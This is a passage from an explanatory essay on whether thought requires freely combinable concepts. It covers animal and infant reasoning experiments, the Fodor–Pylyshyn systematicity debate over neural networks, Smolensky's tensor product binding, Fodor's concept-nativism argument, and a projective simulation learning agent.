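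His case is harder to dismiss than the bee example, because human adults make such estimates too. Someone who glances at two queues and joins the one they judge shorter seems to have decided for a reason. People also remember such estimates and use them later to decide what to do, which makes it harder to call the estimate perception and only the decision thought.

### How much of animal and infant thought is language-like?

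Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that minds use maps, images and magnitudes. They argue, though, that a language of thought is also at work in places where few people had expected it, including vision, infancy and the minds of animals. They look for six properties, which they expect to occur together:

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| **Discrete constituents** | The mind can lose the part that represents an object's colour and keep the part for its shape |
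| **Role-filler independence** | The part for John is the same whether he loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it |
| **Predicate-argument structure** | The representation applies a property to a thing, so it can be true or false |
| **Logical operators** | Some parts stand for "not", "and", "or" or "if" |
| **Inferential promiscuity** | The mind can use the representation in inferences automatically and without words |
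| **Abstract conceptual content** | A part can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour |

In one example, adults looked for a certain kind of picture. When the target was a cup containing a phone, they were more likely to pick a pan containing an egg by mistake, but no more likely to pick a book on a table. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that vision represents containment separately from the things involved.

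The evidence for logical operators comes from games with cups. In the simplest, an experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups, A or B, and then shows that A is empty. Many animals, and children as young as two, then choose B. They might be reasoning "A or B; not A; so B". But Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey pointed out that they might only be thinking "maybe A" and "maybe B", and dropping the first thought when they see that A is empty.

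Mody and Carey therefore used two pairs of cups, with one reward in each pair. If cup A is empty, its partner B must hold a reward, while C and D are still uncertain. Someone who thought only that B, C and D might each hold a reward would have no reason to prefer B. Two-and-a-half-year-olds failed this version, three-year-olds passed, and five-year-olds did best. Griffin, an African grey parrot, chose correctly on nearly every trial in a modified version where guessing would have succeeded a third of the time. Baboons had more moderate success.

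These results rule out the idea that Griffin treats each cup as a separate "maybe", but they don't establish that he has symbols for "or" and "not". He could instead use a mental map marked with each cup's chance of holding a nut, with the chances in each pair adding up to 100%. When one cup turned out to be empty, the chance for the other cup in that pair would rise to 100%.

Carey remains sceptical of the language-like reading. She and Brian Leahy propose that a young child or an animal may simulate one possibility at a time, without representing several as alternatives. An experiment by Engelmann and colleagues counts against this proposal for chimpanzees. The chimpanzees could pull ropes attached to two boxes, one of which held food, and pulling only one rope put the other box out of reach. They usually pulled both when the boxes were opaque and only one when they could see inside, which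 suggests they had both possibilities in mind.

A different task gives the opposite result. When an experimenter drops a reward into an upside-down Y-shaped tube, chimpanzees, monkeys and children under four tend to put a hand under only one of the two exits. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest that seeing the reward already moving encourages these subjects to simulate a single path. That could be right, but it explains the failure after the fact, so it needs its own test.

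The infant studies have a similar history. Ten-month-olds who saw a duck and then a ball come out from behind a screen did not expect to find two objects there, though twelve-month-olds did. Carey took infants' representations of objects to be more like images than sentences. Stavans and Baillargeon later ran a version in which infants first saw what each object was for, such as drawing with a marker or cutting with a knife. Even four-month-olds then looked longer when the screen turned out to hide only one object, suggesting they expected two. The early failures seem to reflect what infants attended to more than what they could represent.

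Even if this evidence is sound, it doesn't show that thought requires free recombination. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the systems they describe are fully systematic, and allow that one mind may contain several languages of thought. They make a good case that some wordless thoughts have separable parts, but an infant could have such thoughts and still be unable to combine most of its concepts with one another.

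### What is left of the necessary half?

There is little support for the claim that all thought requires concepts that combine freely. Davidson's argument would have protected this claim from the animal cases, but it fails, and people's estimates of quantity are a problem for the claim too. Acting for a reason also doesn't seem to require concepts that work in every context. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that a creature can have reasons for what it does without the general conceptual abilities that theoretical reasoning requires. Anyone who still denies that the pigeon or the bee thinks needs to explain what is missing, and citing only the lack of free recombination assumes what is in dispute.

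The claim is easier to defend if it covers only conceptual thought. Beck himself concludes that estimates of quantity have nonconceptual content, which leaves the generality constraint in place for concepts. How much the narrower claim tells us depends on how we use the word "concept". Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, argues that there are two kinds of concept and that only one has the systematicity Fodor and Pylyshyn described, so free recombination would be a mark of only one kind of conceptual thought. He holds that both kinds are central to the mind and that both allow us to credit a creature with beliefs.

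The claim could also be true by definition. The philosopher Andy Clark argued in 1989 that we wouldn't call isolated states thoughts. Brian McLaughlin replied that this would make matters worse for connectionists, since every theory of thinking would then have to account for systematicity. But Clark's point concerns states with no systematic connections. A honeybee that can use one belief to fly both out and home has states with some systematic connections, and so does a creature that thinks in maps.

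To count as thinking about something, a creature probably has to be able to use what it represents in more than one way, which is a much weaker condition than being able to combine concepts freely. The digger wasp can use her measurement of three body lengths only to decide when to stop building, and almost nobody would say that she is thinking about the height of her tower. The bee meets the condition within a narrow range of subjects, and Evans's thinker meets it with every concept she has.

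## Why were neural networks said to be unable to have such concepts?

Neural networks became popular as models of the mind in the 1980s. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) attribute this to advances such as backpropagation, which calculates how to change each of a network's weights to reduce its errors. Many researchers hoped that networks trained this way would replace theories in which the mind processes symbols. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that networks could not explain why thought is systematic unless they were symbol-processing systems underneath. Researchers were still defending that argument in 2026.

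### The argument

It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of thinking has to explain it.
3. Classical systems explain it by their structure, because they build both thoughts from the same symbols by the same rules.
4. Neural networks do not explain it, unless they implement a classical system.
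5. As theories of thinking, then, neural networks either fail or merely implement a classical system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could have compositional concepts by implementing a classical system, which means carrying out the system's operations at a lower level, as a computer's circuits carry out the steps of a program. They denied that a network could have these concepts in some other way, which would have made networks a rival to the classical account of thinking.

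Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the first premise by comparing a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The person with the phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals, and were willing to bet that few could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

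Inference seems to be systematic too. Someone who infers from "John and Mary went to the store" that John went will also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store". A classical system handles both cases with one rule, which detaches a single part from a list joined by "and".

Fodor and Pylyshyn could have argued instead from productivity, the ability to form unlimited thoughts. But David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the connectionist revival, doubted that people have this ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity shows up in thoughts of three or four words, so it doesn't depend on what people could do with unlimited memory.

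Some critics have denied that thought is systematic at all, and Brian McLaughlin defends the claim against them in *Systematicity redux* (2009). Beck's pigeon, which estimates numbers roughly, suggests that not all thought is systematic. But this does little to help connectionists, because people's thoughts about who loves whom are systematic, and a theory of thinking has to explain those even if other thoughts aren't.

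### Why would a network lack structure?

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. To support it, Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a toy network with one node labelled "A&B" and another labelled "A". Activity in the first node excites the second, which represents the inference from "A and B are both true" to "A is true". Although the label "A&B" contains the letter A, the node it names doesn't contain the "A" node. The labels are for our benefit, and the network would run exactly the same way if we swapped them.

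Similarly, a network might have a node for "John loves the girl" and no node for "the girl loves John". A designer could include both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn say a theory must also explain "how nature contrives to produce only systematic minds", and the designer's decision doesn't explain that.

Dividing the thought into features of the kind Geoffrey Hinton had suggested, such as "John as lover" and "the girl as loved", does not help either. If "John as lover" and "John as loved" are two separate, unstructured features, a network could have one without the other, so it could still represent that John loves the girl without being able to represent that the girl loves John.

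Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. They start with a network in which each idea has its own unit, and then say that nothing changes if a pattern over many units replaces the single unit. They make no exception for networks that implement classical systems. If their argument were sound, even those networks would lack compositional representations, but both sides agree that those networks have them.

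One could read the argument as a claim about all non-classical systems, which would exclude networks that implement classical ones. Chalmers replies that the argument would then rest on the assumption that only classical systems can have compositional representations, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Chalmers thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn go wrong when they extend their argument from single units to patterns. A network that always uses the same unit for each concept can't show who loves whom, but one that uses a pattern over many units can change John's pattern depending on whether he loves or is loved. This objection defeats the argument for the fourth premise, though the premise could still be true. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion stands even though their argument for it fails.

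### What is wrong with a complete list?

Connectionists couldn't refute the fourth premise just by building a network that handles every rearrangement correctly. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) uses a language with only four sentences to explain why: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. We can read them as "Ann loves Ann", "Ann loves Bill", "Bill loves Ann" and "Bill loves Bill".

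A mind could store these sentences as a list of four unconnected items, like the calculator that looks up its sums in a table, and its behavior could still be perfectly systematic. With so few sentences, a list may even be the most efficient way to store them.

Suppose we find that every mind that speaks this language has all four sentences. The list gives us no reason to expect this. We can make fifteen lists by choosing one or more of the four sentences, and all are equally good as lists. Only three are systematic: the full list, the list with just aRa and the list with just bRb. Each of the other twelve mentions both Ann and Bill but lacks at least one sentence that could be made from the same parts. If minds were lists, it would be a remarkable coincidence that we never met one of these twelve.

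In a symbolic system, it is no coincidence that a mind has all four sentences. The system has symbols for Ann, Bill and loving, and a rule that if x and y are names, then xRy is a sentence, so any mind with these symbols and this rule can form every combination. Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that such a mind might still store the sentences as a list at some lower level, but they hold that we need to describe the sentences in terms of their parts to explain why the list is complete.

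The example shows why the debate is about more than behaviour. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) criticises most tests of today's networks for measuring only systematic behaviour, when Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about systematic representations.

However, a list could be complete for a reason that has nothing to do with its structure. Suppose children learned this language by memorising whatever they heard from adults who used all four sentences every day. Their lists would always be complete because of how they learned. People can't learn real languages this way, because there are far too many sentences to hear, but the example shows that an explanation can come from how a mind develops as well as from how it represents things.

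### Multiplying names by roles

The best-known attempt to give networks structured representations came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. His 1990 paper *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* described a way of linking any filler, such as Ann, to any role, such as the lover. The method represents fillers and roles as vectors and combines them by multiplication.

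The tensor product of two vectors, written with the sign ⊗, is a grid of numbers, or matrix. We get the number in row i and column j by multiplying the i-th number of the filler by the j-th number of the role. To represent a whole structure, we add up the grids for its filler-role pairs:

S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

In a network, each position in the grid is a unit, and the number there is its level of activity.

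Let Ann be (1, 2) and Bill (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 0) and the role of loved (0, 1). To keep the example small, we leave out the verb, which would need its own role. The table lists each matrix's top row, then its bottom row.

| | Ann loves Bill | Bill loves Ann |
|---|---|---|
| **Lover** | Ann ⊗ (1, 0) = (1, 0), (2, 0) | Bill ⊗ (1, 0) = (3, 0), (1, 0) |
| **Loved** | Bill ⊗ (0, 1) = (0, 3), (0, 1) | Ann ⊗ (0, 1) = (0, 1), (0, 2) |
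| **Sum** | (1, 3), (2, 1) | (3, 1), (1, 2) |

The two thoughts now have different matrices. If we had simply added Ann's vector to Bill's, we would have got (4, 3) for both.

We find the lover by multiplying the matrix by the lover's role, (1, 0). For each row, we multiply each number by the matching number in the role and add the results. For "Ann loves Bill", the top row gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is Ann. Multiplying by the role of loved, (0, 1), gives (3, 1), which is Bill. With the matrix for "Bill loves Ann", the same two multiplications give Bill as the lover and Ann as the loved.

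This works because of how the roles relate to each other. When we multiply the matrix by r₁, we get

S r₁ = f₁ (r₁ · r₁) + f₂ (r₂ · r₁),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding them up. The lover's role multiplied by itself gives 1, and multiplied by the other role it gives 0, so only the first filler is left. Vectors related in this way are called orthonormal. In lecture slides on the method, Penn, in *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, adds that a network can also learn to recover the parts under a weaker condition, linear independence, which for two roles means only that neither is a multiple of the other.

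With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the method keeps one column of units for the lover and another for the loved. Researchers had already built networks with units reserved in this way, and Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* treats them as special cases of his method. But each role can also be spread across both columns. Suppose the lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the loved is (0.8, −0.6), which are orthonormal too. "Ann loves Bill" then becomes (3, −1), (2, 1), and every unit helps to represent both people. Multiplying by the lover's role still gives Ann, since 0.6×3 + 0.8×(−1) = 1 and 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 = 2.

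Smolensky's method is an answer to the fourth premise. The network produces "Ann as lover" and "Ann as loved" by the same multiplication, so it doesn't need a separate, unrelated unit for each. If it can form "Ann loves Bill", it already has what it needs to form "Bill loves Ann". When it learns about Carl, it only needs a vector for him, because the same multiplication can put him into either role.

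The method also helps answer an objection that Fodor and Pylyshyn made to Smolensky's earlier work. He had suggested that a network would represent coffee differently in the context of a can, a tree or a man. They replied that reasoning requires parts to keep their meanings across contexts. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. In the tensor product method, Ann's contribution to the matrix changes with her role, but multiplying the matrix by the right role always gives the same vector for her. The pattern of activity that represents Ann can therefore vary and still represent Ann.

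Nested thoughts need more units. To represent "Carl believes that Ann loves Bill", we can use the matrix for "Ann loves Bill" as a filler and multiply it by another role. If each role is represented by two numbers, each level of nesting doubles the number of units needed. A network of fixed size will eventually run out of units, and Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that adding units to a network changes its connections, whereas a classical machine can be given more memory without changing its program. People run out of memory too, so this is a problem for the network only if we accept that human thought is productive in principle.

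### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. In a classical system, whenever the representation of "Ann loves Bill" is present, so is a symbol for Ann, which can therefore cause things to happen. In Smolensky's system, they argued, only the sum is present. A mathematician can calculate Ann's vector from the sum, but the vector itself isn't in the network, so it can't cause anything.

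The example with spread-out roles shows what they had in mind. The units have the activities 3, −1, 2 and 1, and no row or column of the matrix is Ann's vector, (1, 2), or Bill's, (3, 1). The same matrix is also the sum of different parts. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the fillers would be (3, 2) and (−1, 1), which stand for neither Ann nor Bill. We can't determine from the four numbers alone which division is right.

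But the rest of the network can settle that. Suppose another unit receives the two activities in the top row through connections with weights 0.6 and 0.8. Its activity will be the first number in the lover's vector. Replacing Ann with Carl will change it to Carl's first number, but replacing Bill with someone else will leave it the same. What the network does next can therefore depend on who the lover is, regardless of who is loved. Similarly, when two notes sound together, the air pressure at the ear is a single number at any moment, but a listener can still pick out one note and respond to it.

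Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that the parts of Smolensky's representations have no causal role is unconvincing unless they can explain why a part must have its own location to be a cause. They could say that only the weights and the units' activities cause anything in a network. But by that standard only voltages cause anything in a computer, and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves insist that explanations in terms of symbols are legitimate at their own level. The remaining difference is that a symbol in a computer has its own location, which the parts of Smolensky's representations lack.

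They have a better reply, which is that such a network merely implements a classical system. If a network always has to recover Ann and Bill before it can do anything with the thought, it seems to be carrying out classical operations in an unusual way. Chalmers agrees with them about this. The disagreement lasted for years. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, uses Smolensky's method to argue that networks can account for systematic representations without implementing a classical system. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, objects that Smolensky's vectors encode classical trees, the branching structures that show how a sentence's parts fit together, and that Smolensky's solution still does not work.

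### A network that doesn't unpack its sentences

In an experiment published in 1990, Chalmers tried to show that a network could respond to the structure of a sentence without first taking it apart. The network had to turn active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", into passive ones, such as "Michael is loved by John". The subject, verb and object could each be one of five words, which gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

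One network, a recursive auto-associative memory of the kind Jordan Pollack designed, learned to compress each sentence into a code of 13 numbers. It takes in three items, each represented by 13 units, passes them through a middle layer of only 13 units and tries to reproduce all three as output. If it succeeds, the 13 values in the middle layer must contain everything needed to rebuild the items. The network can also take one of these codes as an input item, so it can encode phrases inside sentences. Chalmers trained it until it could encode and decode all 250 sentences.

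A second network then learned to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive version. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs of sentences and tested it on the 50 active sentences he had left out. When he decoded the results, all 50 were correct. Going from passive to active worked equally well.

A network that had only memorised 75 pairs could not have got the other 50 right. The codes also didn't contain the words as separate symbols, and Chalmers didn't build in a step to extract them. He concluded that his network did not implement a classical system, and that Fodor and McLaughlin were wrong to think a system needs explicit parts to respond to structure.

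Chalmers's 1993 account shows that nobody has to design a step that extracts the names and the verb before rearranging them, but the transforming network may still have learned one. It had its own middle layer, which might have done the extraction, and Chalmers doesn't report any test of what those units did.

The test sentences were also not entirely new, because the first network had already been trained to encode every one of them. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that this network generalised poorly when Chalmers trained it on only a random sample of the sentences. The paper attributes this to the way he had represented the words, and reports perfect generalisation with a different representation.

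Each name had almost certainly appeared in every position during the training of Chalmers's network. Hadley, whose classification Vegner and colleagues use, calls success on such tests weak systematicity. Strong systematicity requires a system to handle words in positions where they never appeared in training, and Hadley considers that closest to what people do. Chalmers himself said his network was not a model of learning, since people can make passives without having heard more than half of all possible sentences.

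### Possible or inevitable?

Another objection from Fodor and McLaughlin applies to both Smolensky and Chalmers. They granted that someone might wire a network so that it could represent aRb if and only if it could represent bRa. But someone could just as well wire one that could represent aRb if and only if it could represent the last of the Mohicans. They wanted to know why minds must be systematic, and showing that a network can be systematic doesn't explain that.

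Chalmers answered that the human brain wouldn't be systematic either if we wired it differently. The relevant question is whether brains that develop under normal conditions always turn out systematic. To explain why they would, connectionists need to identify a property that makes a network systematic and show that development reliably produces networks with that property. He thought researchers had identified such a property but hadn't shown that development reliably produces it, because so little was known about how minds develop.

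He is right that one systematic network disproves the claim that only classical systems can be systematic, even if other networks are unsystematic. But the fourth premise is about explanation, and he concedes that the explanation was incomplete. *On being systematically connectionist*, which discusses models from the early 1990s, reports that no major supporter of the classical view was known to have conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-classical way.

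### Do classical systems guarantee systematicity?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected to the third premise, arguing that if a theory has to show that minds must be systematic, classical theories fail this test too. A classical system has symbols and rules, but its rules need not be general. Its grammar might allow only Ann in the first place of LOVES(x, y) and only Bill in the second. The system could then represent LOVES(ANN, BILL) but not LOVES(BILL, ANN), even though it has symbols for both people and responds to the structure of its representations.

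Aizawa compares this with astronomy. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky, always when it is opposite the sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could match this by adjusting the motion of Mars. In Copernicus's system the two have to coincide, because Mars appears to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, passing between it and the sun. Aizawa holds that classical and connectionist accounts of systematicity are both like Ptolemy's, because each can produce the right result only with an extra assumption chosen for the purpose.

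Robert Hadley argues that in one sense of "necessary" neither neural networks nor classical systems make systematicity necessary, while in another sense some networks do as well as classical systems.

Goodale and Mascarenhas discuss a restricted grammar of this kind and reply that classical systems are systematic "by default". The restricted rule is more complicated than the general one, so a symbolic system, unlike a network, needs extra complexity to be unsystematic. This is an advantage for classical systems, but it depends on what makes one system simpler than another. The general rule is shorter to write down, which would matter if minds tended to acquire the shortest rule that fits their experience. Classicists would have to show that evolution or learning works this way, so they also need an account of development, although theirs may be easier to give.

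Steven Phillips and William Wilson tried to remove the need for a default. They used category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things through the maps between them. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe this work as an attempt to identify the symbolic theories that must be systematic. One idea Phillips and Wilson use is the product. Suppose P is a set of thoughts about who loves whom, with one map from each thought to the lover and another to the loved one. P is a product if, whenever another set Z has its own maps to lovers and loved ones, exactly one map from Z to P keeps each element's lover and loved one the same.

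A product can't leave out any combination of lover and loved. Suppose P lacks the thought that Bill loves Ann, and let Z have a single member. One map sends that member to Bill as the lover, and the other sends it to Ann as the loved. No map from Z to P can agree with both, because P has no thought with Bill as the lover and Ann as the loved, so P is not a product. If Ann and Bill are the only people, a product must contain exactly the four thoughts in Goodale and Mascarenhas's language.

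This gives a precise sense in which some systems must be systematic, but it doesn't explain why minds should contain products. It also doesn't favour symbols over networks, because the definition of a product doesn't involve symbols. Smolensky's matrices for the four thoughts, together with the two multiplications that recover the lover and the loved, also form a product.

### Does it matter if a network "merely" implements a classical system?

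Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that connectionism would lose most of its interest if it were only a theory of implementation. Its supporters pointed out that neurons are slow. A brain can recognise a word in under a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred successive steps, so it must do many things at once. Networks do this, and they also keep working when partly damaged. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a classical system could have the same advantages on suitable hardware, so these facts are evidence about the hardware and not about the structure of thought.

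Chalmers objects that compositionality is only one aspect of the mind. He imagines two behaviourists telling the founders of cognitive science that they must either ignore conditioning, the learned association of stimuli and responses, or accept it and so merely implement behaviourism. The founders could fairly answer that any theory must explain conditioning, but that there is much else to explain. Similarly, a network might combine concepts classically and still offer a new account of perception, memory or judgements of similarity. Chalmers is disputing the word "merely" in the conclusion, not the four premises. His objection succeeds, since a theory can be classical about one aspect of the mind without being classical about the rest.

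A network with abstract compositional concepts has them even if it also implements a classical system, so the 1988 argument gives no reason to think that networks can't have them. Smolensky's method shows that networks can at least represent structure in the way such concepts require. But Smolensky chose the vectors and multiplications himself, so his method doesn't show whether training would lead a network to represent structure this way.

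The demand for an explanation still applies here. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out that a single network with compositional abilities would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict their main criticism. It would also supply the account of development that Chalmers said was missing. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed to have found such a method. Woydt and colleagues and Goodale and Mascarenhas both tested their network and rejected the claim.

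## Can an abstract concept be learned from examples?

Even if training did make networks systematic, they would still face an older argument of Fodor's, from 1975, that no amount of training can give a child or a machine a new basic concept. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, record his own summary of it:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them.
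2. Nobody can learn a basic concept (one that has no other concepts as parts) in this way, because stating the hypothesis already requires the concept.
3. Most concepts are basic.
4. So people don't learn most of their concepts.

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, use a classic kind of experiment to illustrate the problem. People see shapes of different sizes and colours and try to work out which are "daxes". Suppose someone concludes that a dax is anything small or red. To consider that possibility, she must already have been able to think of things as small and as red. According to Fodor, she has found out which of her concepts goes with a new word, but she hasn't learned a new concept.

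Fodor supported the third step by pointing out that attempts to define everyday concepts in simpler terms had failed. He accepted that even the concept of a carburettor must therefore be innate. By 2005 he thought the argument worked without this step. A learner has to think about being an unmarried man to test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men, and Fodor argued that anyone who can do that already has the concept of a bachelor. On this version of the argument, nobody can learn any concept, however complex.

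Fodor allowed that some concepts may not be present from birth. In 2008 he suggested that people first learn a stereotype, and that a brain process other than reasoning then produces the concept. This concession weakens his argument as an objection to neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights by arithmetic. If that counts as testing hypotheses, Fodor has to show that the untrained network already had the concepts it ends up with. Otherwise, his argument doesn't apply, and the only question left is whether to call the process "learning".

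### Carey's placeholders

In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey replies that a learner can start using a symbol before knowing what it means. Her main example is counting. Soon after they turn two, American middle-class children can recite "one, two, three, four" and go through the motions of counting, but they take another year and a half or more to learn how counting gives the number of things. They first learn what "one" means and treat the other number words as if they meant "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and then "three" and "four". At this stage they can't pick out seven objects when asked.

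Infants can keep track of three or four separate objects and estimate larger numbers, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Carey thinks children learn to do this with the help of a memorised list of number words. At first, "five, six, seven" means no more to a child than "e, f, g". Once the child knows what the first few words mean, she notices that each step along the list goes with one more object. She then assumes that the pattern continues, so "seven" must apply to one more than "six". Carey calls this Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The unexplained words are placeholders, and the child gives them meaning by matching the list to sets of objects.

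Georges Rey objects that children must have had the raw ability to represent these numbers all along, and that bootstrapping only brings it into use. As Rule and Piantadosi report, Carey answered that if having a concept requires only the potential to develop it, even extreme opponents of innate concepts would agree that we have all our concepts at birth. She is right that this sense of "having" a concept is too weak to be useful, since it doesn't explain how people come to think about carburettors. But she doesn't specify which analogies children can consider, and bootstrapping needs words or other external symbols, so it can't explain how a creature without them would acquire a new concept.

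### What is there before training?

Rule and Piantadosi explain how Fodor's argument extends to neural networks. A network's design determines which weights it can have, so every state that training could produce is possible from the start. Fodor could say that training merely selects one of these states. But the untrained network "has" them only in Rey's sense, as a blank page "has" every poem that would fit on it without containing any of them.

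Rule and Piantadosi add that learning can let a mind consider hypotheses it previously couldn't. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it can't consider a hypothesis that needs six. If it learns to treat two groups of three symbols as single units, it can combine those units into a six-symbol hypothesis. Fodor regarded such limits as uninteresting because he was asking what a mind with unlimited resources could express. That is a reasonable question about competence, but people and networks all have limits, so whether they can learn concepts is a separate question.

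In *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023), Deigan argues that Fodor's reasoning has a different gap because it overlooks luck. A beginner may hit the bullseye by luck without being able to hit it at will. Similarly, a learner that generates hypotheses at random may test one that it couldn't have called up at will, and keep it if it works. So a learner could test hypotheses about a concept without already having that concept.

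Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* rejects the assumption, shared by Fodor and many of his critics, that what a learner already represents must explain how it comes to represent something new. In some neural networks, changes to the weights explain the new representation, and those weights need not have represented anything beforehand. This is the most direct reply on behalf of networks because it doesn't require training to resemble reasoning.

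At the 2005 symposium, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland presented a network that formed its own groupings. It had one input unit for each of eight plants and animals, and others for the kind of question, such as what the thing can do. The right answer to that question for a canary was that it can grow, move, fly and sing. At first the network treated all eight alike. During training, its middle layer separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and flowers from trees, and finally one bird from another.

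Rogers and McClelland then added three more sets of eight items. No two sets shared any inputs or properties, but the pattern of similarities among items was the same in every set, and all four sets used the same middle layer. After training, items with the same place in different sets produced similar activity in that layer, although the finer details matched less well. The network had grouped things that shared no features, so it had gone beyond the features it started with. Rogers acknowledged that the outcome depended on the network's design and on which features it could detect initially.

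These results are evidence that networks can acquire abstract groupings. They don't resolve Fodor's complaint earlier that day that statistical groupings don't combine. Prototypes have the same problem, as in the pet fish example.

### Abstracting from appearances

Rogers and McClelland chose their network's features in advance, but a network that works from photographs has to find them. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner proposed an account of how deep convolutional networks do this. These layered networks led the field in image recognition at the time.

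He presented it as the solution to an old problem. John Locke had written that the general idea of a triangle can't be equilateral, scalene or any other particular kind, but must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed the suggestion that anyone could have such an idea. He and David Hume held that we reason about triangles by considering particular ones and ignoring whatever doesn't matter, but to do this we must already know what matters.

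According to Buckner, each layer of the network turns the image into a new form that depends less on "nuisance variation", meaning differences that don't affect what kind of thing the image shows. He called this transformational abstraction. A simplified example shows how one layer can ignore a small change of position. The layer applies the same few weights at every point in the image to detect vertical edges, and four neighbouring points might give the values 0, 3, 0, 0. An operation called pooling then keeps the larger value in each pair, which leaves 3, 0. If the edge moves one place to the left, the values become 3, 0, 0, 0, and pooling again leaves 3, 0. The result records that there is an edge in this area, but not its exact position.

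The next layer detects combinations of edges, and later layers detect combinations of those. After many such steps, photographs of chairs taken from different angles can produce similar patterns of activity even though their pixels differ. The general representation of a chair is then a pattern that many different pictures produce, rather than the single picture with incompatible features that Berkeley feared.

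Buckner was careful to claim only that these networks represent categories, not that they have concepts in the stricter sense that requires agreement between people and objective standards of correctness. Tolerating changes in appearance is also only one part of abstraction. A network that only labels photographs uses its representation of chairs for a single response, and the people who supplied the labels have in effect told it which differences to ignore. Its tolerance can also fail. Ried and colleagues cite an algorithm that alters pictures slightly and causes image networks to misclassify them.

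### Twenty-seven numbered objects

The learning agent that Ried and colleagues built in 2019 received no pictures and no features. It had to learn about 27 objects that it knew only by number, from 1 to 27. It could perform six experiments on them, each with three possible outcomes, which gave it 18 predictions to choose from. Three variables that it never saw determined the outcomes:

| Hidden variable | Values | Experiments that depend on it |
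|---|---|---|
| **Mass** | Low, medium, high | Hang the object from a spring; hit it |
| **Charge** | Negative, neutral, positive | Move it past a compass; place it by a known charge |
| **Size** | Small, medium, big | Grasp it; put it in a bucket of water |

Each object had a different combination of the three values (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). In each round, the agent received an object's number, predicted the outcome of one experiment, and rewarded itself if the prediction was correct. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

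The design comes from *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2013). Its agents decide what to do by taking a random walk through a network of "clips", which are fragments of remembered or imagined experience. Ried and colleagues arranged the clips in three layers, with 27 for the objects, nine blank ones in the middle and 18 for the predictions. We can think of the blank clips as labels. On each walk, the agent goes from the object to one label, then to one prediction.

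Each possible step from a clip i to a clip j has a weight, hᵢⱼ. The probability of taking the step is its weight divided by the total weight of all the steps that lead out of i:

P(j|i) = hᵢⱼ / Σₖ hᵢₖ

All the weights start at 1, so an object at first leads to each of the nine labels with a probability of 1/9. If the prediction is correct, both steps that led to it gain weight. Suppose a reward adds 1. The step from the object to the label now has a weight of 2 out of a total of 10, so its probability rises to 20%, and each of the others falls to 10%. The agent also forgets, because every weight drifts back towards 1 unless rewards keep it up. The full rule is

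new h = 1 + (1 − γ)(h − 1) + R,

where γ is the rate of forgetting and R is the reward, which counts only for steps the agent has just taken.

An agent like this could collect rewards by repeating one successful prediction for each object. To prevent this, Ried and colleagues gave it a form of "boredom". Once the agent strongly favours one outcome of an experiment on a particular object, it rejects further predictions about that experiment and walks again until it reaches a different experiment.

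With nine labels for 27 objects, some objects have to share a label. Sharing works best when the objects behave alike. For example, if two objects are both heavy, one label can lead to the right predictions for both when the agent hangs them from a spring or hits them.

### How to find a variable inside the agent

Ried and colleagues then had to determine whether the agent's labels represented mass, charge and size. They define a variable as a property that has exactly one value for every object. A set of labels therefore represents a variable if it is exhaustive, meaning that every object leads strongly to at least one label in the set, and exclusive, meaning that no object leads strongly to more than one.

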